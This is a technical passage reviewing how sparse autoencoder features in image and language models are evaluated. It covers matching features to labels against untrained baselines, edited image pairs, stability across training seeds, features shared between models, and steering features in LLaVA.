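An untrained dictionary shows how much of a score is due to chance and to the structure of the encoder's vectors. Suppose a label applies to 10 of 100 photographs, and a feature is active on 10 photographs picked at random. On average the two sets share one photograph, which gives an F1 of 0.1. But a researcher looks for the best match in the whole dictionary, and larger dictionaries produce better matches by chance. The best F1 is most likely 0.4 among 128 such features and 0.5 among 4,096.

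Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, based a test on this control. They used CUB, a set of bird photographs labelled for 312 attributes such as "striped breast", and COCO, which has labels for 80 kinds of object. For each dataset, they trained TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs with 128 to 4,096 features on class tokens from CLIP and DINOv2. All but the JumpReLU SAEs had 32 active features.

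A feature counts as active on an image if its activation is above zero. Let $TP$ be the number of images with both the label and the active feature, $FP$ the number with only the feature, and $FN$ the number with only the label. One-to-one matching picks the feature with the highest

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}$$

for each label, and the dictionary's matching score is the average over all labels.

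### Splitting and absorption

One-to-one matching can underrate a dictionary because of feature splitting, where several features each cover part of one concept. For example, if 100 images show dogs, and one feature is active only on 50 of them and another only on the other 50, each has an F1 of 0.67, although together they identify the dog images perfectly.

Absorption, as when a poodle feature fires in place of the dog feature, can leave F1 almost unchanged. If 10 of the 100 dogs are poodles, the dog feature still has an F1 of 0.95, even though anyone who uses it to find dogs will miss every poodle. If features for terriers, hounds and other breeds absorb the concept in the same way, the dog feature fires on few dogs and its F1 falls sharply.

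A dictionary can also merge concepts that tend to occur together. In one of Klotz and colleagues' dictionaries, the four images that most strongly activated the best match for "sports ball" all related to tennis, and one showed no ball. Merging lowers precision, so adding more features to the match cannot fix it.

In language models, researchers measure splitting and absorption with the first letters of words, which are easy to label exactly. *Tree SAE* (2026) describes the usual procedure, in which a letter counts as split if adding another feature raises F1 by more than 0.03. For absorption, researchers find the letter's direction in the original vectors, then count the cases where the letter's main features fail to detect it.

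Splitting a feature into several can be useful. Choi and colleagues trained CLIP dictionaries with a method that solves for each input's activations separately. A dictionary four times as wide as the representation had a "golden retriever" feature. In a dictionary 16 times as wide, this corresponded to six features, for details such as fur, tails, muzzle shapes and puppies. The six features describe the picture in more detail, though the single feature might match the label better. Width may not be the only cause of the split, since the wider dictionary also had about 128 active features instead of 32. ReLU and TopK dictionaries kept almost the same retriever feature at both widths.

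### Building a set of features for one label

Klotz and colleagues also use a greedy procedure to match each label to a small set of features, to allow for a concept being split across several features. The set counts as active if any feature in it is active. In this invented example, a 1 means that the label applies or the feature is active.

| Photograph | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
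|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label "dog" | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Furry animals | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Terriers | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Poodles | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

1. The program scores each feature against the label with $F_{0.5}$, a version of F1 that gives precision more weight. Terriers score 0.91, furry animals 0.79 and poodles 0.56, so it picks terriers. The F1 of this one-member set is 0.80.
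2. It removes the photographs that the terrier feature covers, leaving 5 and 6. Against these, poodles score 0.71 and furry animals 0.29. It adds the poodle feature, and the set's F1 rises to 0.92.
3. No photographs with the label remain, so another feature cannot improve the match, and the program stops.

One-to-one matching would have picked the furry-animal feature, with an F1 of 0.86. Taking the two best individual features would not have helped, because the terrier feature adds nothing to the furry-animal feature. The same problem appears in real dictionaries. For a Matryoshka SAE with 2,048 features on COCO, greedily built sets of up to ten features beat an untrained SAE by 0.40, while the ten best individual features beat it by only 0.16.

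Klotz and colleagues limit the sets to three features by default. When they allowed 20, half of the bird attributes needed five or fewer, and very few needed more than ten. They suggest that the SAE has not properly learned the attributes that need so many.

Joining features with "or" works when each covers some of the examples, as with breeds of dog. It does not work for the paper's own example of a "striped belly" concept split into a feature for stripes and another for bellies, because a striped belly needs both at once. (The formula for the overall score shows "and", but this looks like a misprint, since the matching algorithm and the later perturbation test both use "or".)

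### Subtracting the untrained score

The matching score of an untrained TopK SAE rose steadily as Klotz and colleagues widened it from 128 to 4,096 features, for both datasets and both encoders. To compare dictionaries of different widths, they therefore subtract the score that an untrained SAE gets with the same matching procedure:

$$\Delta\text{MATCHScore} = \text{MATCHScore} - F_{1,\text{untrained}}.$$

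The correction may be too small. CLIP's vectors lie in a narrow cone, so unless the program centres them first, an untrained TopK SAE may pick many of the same features for every image, and those features can't match a rare label. Random features that are active as often as the trained ones would be a harder baseline to beat.

Even before any correction, trained SAEs score well below linear classifiers that learn each label from the original vectors, so the vectors contain label information that small sets of features do not capture. But errors in the labels also lower the score. The features that matched "orange upperparts" activated on orange birds, several of which had orange underparts instead. Some striped birds in CUB lack the "striped" label. A feature can also represent something that nobody labelled.

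### Pairs of images that differ in one attribute

A feature might match the label "umbrella" because it responds to wet streets. Klotz and colleagues tested for this with pairs of images that differ in one labelled attribute. An earlier benchmark used collages of separate objects, which are much simpler than ordinary photographs.

For synCUB, the image generator Flux2 received a photograph of a bird and another showing the desired attribute. It changed, for example, a solid breast pattern to a spotted one while keeping the bird, its pose and the background the same. The final set has 2,933 pairs and covers 43 attributes. For synCOCO, Flux2 removed every instance of one kind of object from a scene. Klotz and colleagues did not add objects, since a car in place of a table would look implausible. They generated 9,000 pairs and kept 2,534.

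People checked every pair in synCOCO, but in synCUB they checked only the pairs that an automatic classifier had flagged. A later blind check suggested that about a tenth of the unflagged pairs were faulty.

The next step is to see whether the matched features respond in the right direction. Let $m$ be 1 if any feature in a label's set is active on an image, and 0 otherwise. Averaging over all pairs gives

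$$\Delta = \operatorname{avg}\,(m_{\text{after}} - m_{\text{before}}), \qquad \text{TAPAScore} = \Delta_{\text{added}} - \Delta_{\text{removed}}.$$

Suppose 100 edits each turn a solid breast into a spotted one. The features for "spotted" switch on in 40 pairs and off in 5, so $\Delta_{\text{added}} = 0.35$. The features for "solid" switch off in 30 pairs and on in 10, so $\Delta_{\text{removed}} = -0.20$. The score is 0.55. A perfect score would be 2 on synCUB and 1 on synCOCO, where nothing is added.

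An edit can also affect features matched to attributes that should have stayed the same. With the greedy matching, these sets of features switched on or off in 12 per cent of cases on synCOCO and 21 per cent on synCUB. The synCUB rate is high for an edit that should change a single attribute, though Klotz and colleagues call these rates low. Some of the switching on synCUB may be legitimate because its attributes overlap. For example, changing the colour of the breast can change the colour of the underparts. Random switching in both directions would mostly cancel out in TAPAScore, so it could not produce a high score.

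### Which measures tell trained from untrained

Klotz and colleagues ran the same tests on trained SAEs, an untrained SAE and random activations. The tests also included the MonoSemanticity score and two other existing measures. The Feature Monosemanticity Score uses a predictor trained to relate features to labels. CKNNA measures whether images that are close together in the original space stay close together in the SAE's activations.

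| Measure | Trained compared with untrained SAE |
|---|---|
| MonoSemanticity | little difference on either dataset |
| Feature Monosemanticity | little difference on CUB, clear difference on COCO |
| CKNNA | higher for the untrained SAE |
| Label matching | clearly higher for trained SAEs |
| TAPAScore | near zero for the untrained SAE and random activations |

The CKNNA result makes sense because random projections tend to preserve distances, so closeness to the original space is no evidence that a dictionary has learned concepts. The MonoSemanticity result agrees with the earlier satellite study, in which dictionaries with an untrained decoder came close to trained ones. This result is only a limited criticism of the score, because Klotz and colleagues averaged it over every feature, a use it was not designed for, and an average can hide differences among the best features. The result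 also does not overturn the evidence that people's judgements agree with the score when two features differ widely.

### Wider dictionaries

The table gives the results for CLIP as the dictionaries widen from 128 to 4,096 features. Matching scores are relative to an untrained SAE.

| Dataset | SAE | Label matching | Response to edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUB | BatchTopK | best at 512 features | closely follows matching |
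| CUB | Matryoshka | best at 256 | closely follows matching |
| CUB | TopK | rises until 2,048 | peaks early, then falls sharply |
| CUB | JumpReLU | dips at 256, then rises | roughly constant |
| COCO | BatchTopK, TopK | rises, then levels off | falls beyond about 1,024 |
| COCO | JumpReLU | rises, then levels off | falls slightly at 4,096 |
| COCO | Matryoshka | rises, then levels off | rises until 2,048 |

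Klotz and colleagues conclude that wider dictionaries match labels better but can respond less reliably when the attribute changes, and they recommend moderate widths. The pattern was clearest for TopK on both datasets and for BatchTopK on COCO. The decline was milder with DINOv2, and the Matryoshka SAE's response on synCUB kept improving up to the largest size.

Feature splitting may explain the decline. A wide dictionary could have one feature for spotted sparrows and another for spotted thrushes. Together they would match the label "spotted" well, but neither would necessarily activate when an edit adds spots to a gull.

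This advice may not apply to the much larger dictionaries commonly used. For CLIP, the widest dictionary tested here has an expansion factor of only 4, and a "moderate" one has no expansion. CUB has only about 6,000 training photographs, so with 4,096 features and 32 active per photograph, the average feature is active on about 47 photographs. The reconstruction error of BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs rose with width on CUB, which Klotz and colleagues attribute to overfitting. With a larger labelled dataset, a wider dictionary might therefore do better.

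### Groups of classes and random directions

Olson and colleagues used ImageNet's classes as labels, along with the tree of concepts that groups them. In this tree, orcas and grey whales come under "whale". For each feature, they found the smallest branch containing every class that activated it. The feature's coverage is the share of classes in that branch that activate it. If a feature is active on three of a branch's four classes, its coverage is 0.75.

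Across all 40 layers of a DINOv2 model, 479 SAE features had a coverage above 0.99, compared with six of the same number of random vectors and none of the model's original coordinates. In layer 36 alone, 90 features each completely covered a group of several classes, such as whales, warships or woodwind instruments.

The 479 features are only about 0.1 per cent of all 491,520. The random vectors may also have been an easy baseline to beat, because without a sparsity rule, a random direction is active on about half of all images and will rarely be specific to a small group of classes.

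### Sparse probing

Sparse probing tests whether a few features are enough to recognise a concept. It selects the one or five features that best separate images of a class from other images, then trains a linear classifier on their activations. Unlike F1 matching, it uses the strength of each activation and can weight features differently.

Choi and colleagues ran this test on six image classification datasets with dictionaries of 12,288 features, about 128 of them active. They measured the area under the precision–recall curve, which is 1 for a perfect classifier. Random guessing scores about the share of images that belong to the class, which is 0.01 for one of 100 equally common classes.

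| Method | CLIP, one feature | CLIP, five | DINOv2, one feature | DINOv2, five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.53 |
| TopK | 0.46 | 0.53 | 0.43 | 0.53 |
| BatchTopK | 0.45 | 0.52 | 0.43 | 0.53 |
| Matryoshka (nested dictionary) | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.42 | 0.51 |
| Matching pursuit | 0.49 | 0.57 | 0.44 | 0.54 |
| iSAE (allows negative activations) | 0.24 | 0.50 | 0.24 | 0.47 |
| Choi and colleagues' method | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.44 | 0.50 |

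For every method except iSAE, one feature contains most of the information that five do. The other four raise the score by 0.03 to 0.10, which may be because a concept is split across several features. The ReLU SAE does as well as most of its successors. The comparison has no untrained dictionary, so it is unclear how much of these scores comes from training.

The differences between methods are small, so the noise in the test matters. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026), Chanin repeated a set of standard tests five times on one SAE for the language model Gemma 2 2B. Scores for sparse probing with five features varied by 0.3 per cent or less, so a difference of about 0.01 was meaningful. Two other common tests, Targeted Probe Perturbation and Spurious Correlation Removal, were so unreliable at their standard settings that Chanin advises against using them. These tests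 used text, and the noise on image datasets could differ.

### Random controls in language models

The most detailed comparisons with random dictionaries come from text models. Korznikov and colleagues trained ordinary SAEs on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B, as well as versions in which part of the SAE stayed random. The table gives results for BatchTopK SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma, with about 160 active features. Guessing would score 0.50 on the probing test.

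| SAE | Variance explained | Probing, one feature |
|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 85% | 0.72 |
| Directions fixed at random | 57% | 0.69 |
| Directions kept close to random | 79% | 0.66 |
| Encoder weights fixed at random | 48% | 0.64 |

In an automated test of feature descriptions, the fully trained SAE scored 0.90 and the one with directions close to random scored 0.88. The two also did about equally well when researchers used their features to edit the model's factual answers.

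Korznikov and colleagues compared fully trained SAEs with the random versions across layers, models and two kinds of SAE. The trained SAE explained significantly more variance in all 30 comparisons and did significantly better at probing in 21, although they describe the random versions as matching trained SAEs. Each setting had only three training runs, so the other nine probing comparisons do not show that the SAEs perform equally well.

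The two versions with random directions are still partly trained, because their encoders learn when each feature should be active. A direction counts as "close to random" if its cosine similarity with its starting direction is at least 0.8, so it can still have a cosine similarity of about 0.6 with a real concept's direction. The version with a random encoder is closest to Klotz and colleagues' untrained SAE, although it still learns its thresholds and directions. This version did worst at probing, and only about 30 per cent of its features scored above 0.7 on the description test.

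Another control trains the SAE normally, but on an untrained network. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, replaced the weights of Pythia language models with random values. In the largest model, with 6.9 billion parameters, automated scores for feature descriptions largely overlapped with those for the trained network. When the researchers instead replaced each input token's vector with fresh noise, scores fell to near chance.

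A likely reason is that text is already sparse, because most words are rare, and a random network may preserve that structure. However, features in the trained network became less tied to single tokens in deeper layers, while those in the random networks mostly stayed tied to one or a few. Descriptions of features tied to so few tokens can be accurate without showing that the network has learned anything.

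No one seems to have repeated this with an untrained image encoder. Such an encoder would probably preserve some colours and textures, which might be enough for features to match labels such as "blue". *From Noise to Narrative* (2025) describes the reverse experiment, training SAEs on a trained vision transformer's responses to pure noise. The SAEs still found concepts, including in the middle layers, where the paper suggests that the transformer imposes structure absent from its input. Some features may therefore reflect what the network tends to do with any input rather than what is in a picture.

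### The critics and the defenders

Heap and colleagues call the usual scores useful but insufficient, and recommend random networks as a routine control. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not of SAEs themselves.

According to the forum post *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, Adam Karvonen, Sam Marks and other researchers accepted Heap and colleagues' findings as valid but attributed them partly to the automatic procedure for describing features. A procedure that rewards accurate descriptions of single-word features will give random networks high scores. Their reply defends SAEs but also supports the critics' point about the scores.

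Klotz and colleagues' image results partly support the critics. Some popular measures fail to show that a trained dictionary is better than an untrained one, but label matching and the edited images suggest that training adds something people can recognise, at least for birds and common objects.

Existing labels cannot test every use of a dictionary. *Position* (2025) recommends SAEs for discovering unknown concepts, which have no labels in advance. After finding such a concept, a researcher can still label new images for it, create edited pairs, and check whether an untrained dictionary of the same width contains an equally good match.

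## Whether a second training run finds the same features

Tests that use matching labels or edited images evaluate one dictionary at a time. Training the dictionary again on the same data can produce different features. In an example from *Archetypal SAE* (Fel, Lubana and colleagues, 2025), the second most important feature for rabbits in one SAE had no close counterpart in another, where the most similar direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.58.

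The random choices in training, such as the starting values and the order of the data, depend on a number called the seed. A feature that appears with one seed and not with another may reflect the training run more than the model. Song, Muhamed and colleagues point out in *Position* (2025) that researchers who cannot match new features to old ones have to name them again after every run. Anyone who removes a feature to correct a model also assumes that the feature is not just an accident of one run.

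### Measuring stability

Let two SAEs have $c$ features each, with directions $d_k$ and $d'_k$ of length one. Their stability is the average cosine similarity after the best one-to-one matching:

$$\text{Stability} = \max_{\pi}\ \frac{1}{c}\sum_{k=1}^{c} d_k \cdot d'_{\pi(k)},$$

where $\pi$ gives each feature of the first SAE a different partner in the second. A standard procedure, the Hungarian algorithm, finds the best matching. Two identical dictionaries score 1 even if they list their features in a different order.

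An average stability of 0.5 could mean either that half the features recur exactly and the rest have no counterpart, or that every feature has a counterpart 60 degrees away.

### Common features recur, rare ones often do not

Papadimitriou and colleagues trained five SAEs, each with 4,096 features, on the same SigLIP 2 vectors using different seeds. The average stability between runs was only 0.16, but it rose to 0.92 when they compared just the 512 most energetic features from each run. Those 512 features accounted for about 99 per cent of the energy.

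These two figures imply that the other 3,584 features average at most about 0.05. Random directions of length one in a thousand-dimensional space would score about 0.1, because each is matched with the closest of thousands. A likely reason for the lower figure is that training allows directions shorter than one, and the paper's formula does not correct for length. The overall score may therefore understate how well the rare features agree.

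The most energetic features also changed little between training mixtures with more images and mixtures with more captions. The evidence is a visual comparison of two-dimensional maps of the directions from seven mixtures, with no stability score. The mixtures differed only in their balance of images and captions, so the comparison does not show how a different collection of photographs would affect the features.

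The result is reassuring for anyone studying what most images have in common, because the stable features include "red" and "two women". Many unstable features are coherent but rare, such as those for yaks and Valentine's Day hearts. A yak feature has little energy because yaks are rare, even if it identifies every yak correctly. Someone auditing a dataset for unusual content needs these rare features, but a single run may miss them even when the training data contains examples.

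Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, studied individual features across 96 SAEs for the language model GPT-2. They counted a feature as reappearing in another run if that run had a direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to it. The average feature reappeared in about 75 per cent of the other runs. Many features reappeared in nearly all runs, a smaller group in almost none, and relatively few were in between.

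The unstable features were active less than half as often as the stable ones. Removing them damaged the reconstruction much less, even when the researchers removed four times as many to compensate. Yet the unstable features from different runs occupied much the same region of the space. For example, one run might describe a plane with a horizontal and a vertical direction, while another describes the same plane with two diagonals. This suggests that some instability comes from an arbitrary choice of directions rather than from noise. However, the region covers about 60 per cent of the available dimensions, so finding the same region is a much weaker form of consistency than finding the same features.

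Gerasimov and colleagues also pooled the features of several runs and built a new SAE from those that recurred most often. After brief further training, it reconstructed the vectors almost as well as an ordinary SAE. Pooling could also help with rare concepts if researchers kept features that appear in only some runs, such as the yak features, and tested them separately.

### When a dictionary should be unique

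Song and colleagues cite a theorem that gives conditions under which two runs must find the same dictionary, apart from the order and scale of its features. Every representation has to be an exact sum of $k$ features, and no two different sets of activations with $k$ active features may produce the same vector. The data must also cover enough combinations of features. The theorem guarantees uniqueness with a suitable set of

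$$n = k\binom{c}{k}^2$$

examples. For 4,096 features with 20 active, this is more than $10^{100}$, and real SAEs never reconstruct their data exactly. The theorem therefore shows that a wide dictionary can be unique in principle, but offers no guarantee for a real one.

In an artificial test with 16 true features in eight dimensions, TopK SAEs recovered the features with an average similarity of 0.97, against 0.63 for ReLU SAEs. On language-model vectors, TopK SAEs reached a stability of about 0.80, and frequent features were again more consistent. Other studies, including Fel and colleagues' work on DINOv2, find ReLU SAEs more stable than TopK SAEs (0.71 against 0.54 on DINOv2). Dead features may explain part of the disagreement between studies, since they never learn and so nothing makes them match between runs.

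### Keeping directions close to the data

Fel and colleagues tried to prevent instability by restricting where the directions can point. If the rows of $A$ are the representations, an archetypal SAE builds its dictionary as

$$D = WA, \qquad W_{ki} \ge 0, \qquad \sum_i W_{ki} = 1.$$

Each direction is then a weighted average of real representations, which places it inside their convex hull, the smallest convex region that contains them all. With hundreds of millions of tokens, $W$ would be far too large. The practical version replaces $A$ with a matrix $C$ of 32,000 cluster averages and allows a small correction:

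$$D = WC + \Lambda, \qquad \lVert \Lambda_k \rVert \le \delta.$$

On DINOv2, with 2,000 features, this relaxed archetypal SAE had a stability of 0.93, compared with 0.54 for TopK. Explained variance was almost the same, at 89.3 and 89.5 per cent. The method also did better on collages of four known objects, where the researchers looked for a single feature that detected each object. With SigLIP, its average accuracy was 0.96, compared with 0.83 for TopK.

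Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Ablating Archetypes*, found a flaw in the stability comparison. Every archetypal run started from the same cluster averages, so the dictionaries were identical before training, while the ordinary SAEs started from different random directions. They gave an ordinary TopK SAE the same starting point as the archetypal one and repeated the comparison on DINOv2. The table converts the distances they reported to stability.

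| SAE | Stability | Explained variance |
|---|---|---|
| TopK, random start | 0.57 | 57.3% |
| Archetypal, cluster averages as start | 0.76 | 54.2% |
| TopK, cluster averages as start | 0.93 | 57.0% |

The shared start accounts for the improvement, and the archetypal restriction reduces it. The restriction also slowed convergence in a further test on a language model, where both kinds of SAE started from different random dictionaries. After 50 million tokens, the average distance from a direction to its nearest counterpart in the other run was about 0.17 for ordinary SAEs and 0.35 for archetypal ones.

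These experiments covered only DINOv2 on pictures of rabbits and one layer of one small language model, with no search for better settings, so the restriction might help elsewhere. The criticism also doesn't affect the collage result, because that test does not compare runs. Starting two runs from the same dictionary can still help carry names from one run to the next. But if those runs end with similar dictionaries, that is little evidence that the features belong to the model.

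Brzozowski and Chung identify a second problem, which affects any stability score based on cosine similarity. If all representations lie far from the origin in roughly the same direction, their cluster averages look similar whatever they represent. For DINOv2, the average similarity between two cluster averages was 0.30, and it fell to zero after the researchers subtracted the overall mean. The same effect could inflate the 0.92 for SigLIP 2, since many of its high-energy features point along the gap between images and text. Pairing the 512 features at random would show how much of the score comes from a shared direction.

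### Replacing the encoder with sparse coding

In October 2026, Choi and colleagues proposed returning to sparse coding, the approach Olshausen and Field used in 1996, to remedy the instability. They suspected that the one-pass encoder caused some of it, because the encoder's activations are only approximate and training uses them to adjust the directions. On one artificial dataset, a ReLU SAE explained 66 per cent of the variance. Solving for the best activations with the same dictionary raised this to 89 per cent.

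Their method, ConSDL, has no encoder and repeats three steps. First, it solves for the activations of each representation $a$ with the directions held fixed:

$$z = \arg\min_{z \ge 0}\ \tfrac12\Big\lVert a - b - \sum_k z_k d_k \Big\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_k z_k.$$

The second step keeps the selected features and solves again without the L1 penalty, to undo the shrinkage that penalty causes. The third step updates the directions to reduce the sum of the reconstruction error and a penalty on features that are active together and point in nearly the same direction. If $s$ is the cosine similarity between an active feature and the most similar other active feature, this penalty is the average of $(s-\mu)^2$ over all cases where $s$ exceeds a margin $\mu$.

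Choi and colleagues compared ConSDL with six kinds of SAE on CLIP, DINOv2 and two small language models, using three widths, three sparsity levels and three seeds. They measured the similarity of matched directions and the correlation of matched activations. The SAE figures below are approximate and come from the reported percentage gains.

| Method | Directions | Activations |
|---|---|---|
| Average of six SAEs | 0.71 | 0.57 |
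| Best SAE on each measure | 0.82 | 0.69 |
| ConSDL | 0.84 | 0.78 |

The gains over the average SAE are 17.6 and 35.9 per cent, but the directions are only 1.9 per cent more consistent than those of the best SAE. The improvement is clearer in the consistency of when features are active. Matching pursuit, which also chooses features separately for each input, had nearly as consistent directions but much less consistent activations.

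Duplicate features can make a dictionary look more stable than it is. In the widest CLIP dictionary, ConSDL without the similarity penalty had a direction score of 0.85, but 5,564 of its 12,288 features were near-copies of others. Adding the penalty left one duplicate and lowered the score to 0.78. In this setting, about 9,000 ConSDL features had a close match in the other runs, compared with about 4,000 for a ReLU SAE. ConSDL probably stabilises some rarer features too, although this count does not show which ones.

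In Choi and colleagues' artificial data, methods whose runs agreed more also recovered the true features better, with a correlation of 0.90 for directions and 0.99 for activations. This supports using stability as a guide to quality when the true features are unknown. The drawback of ConSDL is the computation needed to solve a separate problem for every input. The researchers have not tested it on models with billions of parameters.

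### Does removing a matched feature have the same effect?

Two features with the same direction can still be active on different parts of a picture. Li's *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (November 2026) therefore compares what happens when a researcher removes each of them. The test subtracts a feature's contribution from every token at one layer of an image encoder, runs the remaining layers, and records the change in the output, $\delta$. It then does the same with the matched feature from another seed, which gives $\delta'$. The error is

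$$\epsilon = \frac{\sum \lVert \delta' - \delta \rVert^2}{\sum \lVert \delta \rVert^2},$$

summed over 500 images that neither SAE saw in training. A pair passes if $\epsilon$ is at most 0.25. A matched feature whose removal has the right effect at half the strength just passes.

Li trained five SAEs in each of three settings and tested 2,560 matched pairs per setting. In the table, a close match is a pair whose directions and encoder weights both have cosine similarities above 0.7.

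| Encoder and layer | Features | Active per token | Close matches | Pairs that pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 6,144 | 552 | 20% | 12% |
| SigLIP, layer 11 | 6,144 | 223 | 52% | 41% |
| DINOv2, layer 11 | 3,072 | 76 | 79% | 70% |

No pair passed when the second SAE had random, untrained directions or when Li shuffled the matches, so the passes are not due to chance. But even among close matches, 11 to 41 per cent fail.

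The reason is visible at the edited layer. Let $c$ now be the cosine similarity of the two directions, $\rho$ the cosine similarity of their activations across tokens, and $r$ the ratio of their overall strengths. The error at that layer is

$$1 + r^2 - 2rc\rho.$$

If the directions are almost identical ($c = 0.98$) and equally strong ($r = 1$), but the activations agree only moderately ($\rho = 0.8$), the error is 0.43 and the pair fails. With $\rho = 0.9$, the error is 0.24 and the pair passes. This formula correctly predicted the result of the full test for all but 23 to 34 pairs per setting, and it doesn't require a pass through the later layers. ConSDL's more consistent activations should therefore help removals carry over between training runs, though neither paper tests this.

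Li also checked whether failures occur because one feature has split into several in the other SAE. Replacing the match with a weighted sum of all the second SAE's features raised the number of passes only slightly, for example from 1,057 to 1,104 for SigLIP, so splitting explains few failures. The check could not detect the rotated directions that Gerasimov and colleagues describe, because rescaling two diagonal contributions does not generally reproduce a horizontal one.

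The width of the dictionary matters more. In the DINOv2 layer 11 setting that Li used to develop the test, SAEs with 6,144 features had a pass rate of 41 per cent, compared with 70 per cent for SAEs with half as many. All these SAEs learned from only 4,000 images, so more data might make the wider ones more consistent. The number of features that passed with their matches in all four other runs ranged from 50 of 640 in the worst setting to 368 in the best.

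### Features shared by different models

Researchers can also test whether the same features appear across different models, not just across seeds. A feature that appears in DINOv2, SigLIP and an ordinary image classifier is unlikely to be a quirk of one of them. In *Universal Sparse Autoencoders*, Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues (2025) trained one set of features for these three models. Each model has its own encoder and directions, but a given feature, such as feature 500, should mean the same thing in all three.

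At each training step, the program picks one model $i$ at random and encodes its representations as activations $z$. It then uses $z$ to rebuild the representations of every model for the same images:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_j \big\lVert A^{(j)} - z\,D^{(j)} \big\rVert_F.$$

The shared features included ones for colours, shapes, parts and whole objects. The most widely shared features tended to be the most important, much as the features with the most energy are the most stable across seeds. Some features appeared only in DINOv2.

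Zhu and Luo (2026), in *Learning a Unified Cross-Model Semantic Dictionary via Gated Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders*, measured how well a universal SAE rebuilds one model's vectors from another model's activations. The SAE explained only 20 per cent of the variance, compared with 61 per cent when it used the model's own activations, so the activations are far from interchangeable.

Their own method, published in November 2026, learns a single shared dictionary plus a private one for each model. Fixed random projections first give all models' vectors the same number of dimensions. One encoder then computes activations $z_i$ for each model $i$, and a learned gate $g$, with a value between 0 and 1 for every feature, divides them between the dictionaries:

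$$a_i \approx (g \odot z_i)\,D^{\text{shared}} + \big((1-g) \odot z_i\big)\,D_i^{\text{private}},$$

where $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. For the same three models, the shared dictionary alone explained about 54 per cent of the variance, and both together explained 60. The private dictionaries alone explained 11 per cent.

These figures do not show that the models share 90 per cent of what they represent, because the loss rewards the shared dictionary for reconstructing the vectors by itself and rewards the models for activating the same shared features on the same image. Zhu and Luo provide better evidence from a test on 50,000 validation images. They took one model's shared reconstruction of an image and searched for the same image among another model's reconstructions. The search succeeded up to a hundred times as often as chance, but the success rate was still low. Without the shared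 dictionary, results were close to chance.

The shared dictionary explained about half the variance in CLIP, which was not used to train it. Adding a private dictionary for CLIP raised this to 83 per cent. The shared dictionary therefore did not capture a good deal of CLIP, even though a newly trained linear layer had first adapted CLIP's vectors to it.

### What agreement between models means

*A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity* (Dhimoila, Picard and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes translation, where one model's activations can rebuild another model's vectors, from concept consistency, where both models activate the same features on the same image. Neither guarantees the other in practice. Two different pairs of features can build the same vector exactly, as in the earlier example of $(4, 3)$. If two models' encoders use different pairs, translation is perfect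 even though the active features differ. Conversely, two models could agree on a few features that leave out most of what either represents.

Dhimoila and colleagues checked their agreement measure against human judgements. Participants saw the top images for a feature and chose which of two other sets came from its counterpart. The odds of a correct choice were 1.5 times higher for features with high agreement than for equally well-extracted features with low agreement. They also found that matching only the overall distributions of two models' vectors did not reliably align individual images, but adding known pairs for 1 per cent of the data recovered the alignment.

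Agreement between separately trained models is good evidence that a feature does not depend on one model's architecture or starting values. It is weaker evidence that the feature represents a single concept, because other models trained on captions could learn the same mixed "pool" feature as CLIP. Agreement also does not show that either model uses the feature to produce its output. A feature found in only one model is not necessarily spurious. DINOv2 learned without captions or labels, so some of its unique features may reflect a real difference in what it learned.

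## Testing features by changing them

A feature can recur in every training run and match a label well even if the model never uses it. To test whether the model uses a feature, researchers change it while the model runs and look at the output, a method called steering. If a feature carries the concept of pencils, raising its activation should make the model write about pencils, and removing it should make the model overlook them. The rest of the output should hardly change. This condition matters because a large enough disturbance will alter any answer.

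### One edit, step by step

1. Run the model up to the layer that the SAE was trained on, and take the representation $a$ of each token.
2. Encode $a$ into activations $z$.
3. Set the activation of the chosen feature $k$ to a value $\alpha$ and leave the others alone. Setting $\alpha = 0$ removes the feature.
4. Decode the activations and put the result in place of $a$.
5. Run the remaining layers as usual.

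The fourth step causes a problem because the decoded vector lacks whatever the SAE fails to reconstruct. The output can therefore change even if nobody changes a feature. For example, PatchSAE's reconstructions lowered CLIP's accuracy.

One remedy is to save the error $e = a - \hat a$ before the edit and add it back afterwards, as Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, do for a language model. Decoding only adds up directions, so everything except the edited feature cancels out:

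$$a' = \hat a + (\alpha - z_k)\,d_k + e = a + (\alpha - z_k)\,d_k.$$

If a feature has an activation of 2 and a researcher sets it to 10, the edit adds 8 times the feature's direction to the original vector. This method keeps the dictionary's reconstruction error, which may contain part of the concept, so setting the activation to 0 can leave some of the concept behind.

Steering with a dictionary feature is similar to a simpler method, difference-of-means steering, which also adds a multiple of one direction to the representation. The simpler method finds that direction by subtracting the average representation of inputs without the concept from the average representation of inputs with it, so it needs labelled examples but no dictionary.

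### Adding a concept to LLaVA's answers

*Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* inserts an SAE between CLIP and the rest of LLaVA-1.5. The researchers set one feature to the same value on every image token and did not add the SAE's reconstruction error back. When they gave LLaVA a blank white image and asked for a short love poem, the poem was about love and the colour white. As they raised the value of a pencil feature, the poem took on the attributes of pencils and was eventually only about pencils.

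Negative values had the opposite effect. For a photograph of a cutting board with knives and strawberries, LLaVA first misidentified the knives as wooden utensils and then left them out, while still describing the board and the strawberries. This selectivity is desirable, but the evidence for suppression is limited to a few examples. Negative values also do more than remove a feature, because they push the vector away from the feature's direction.

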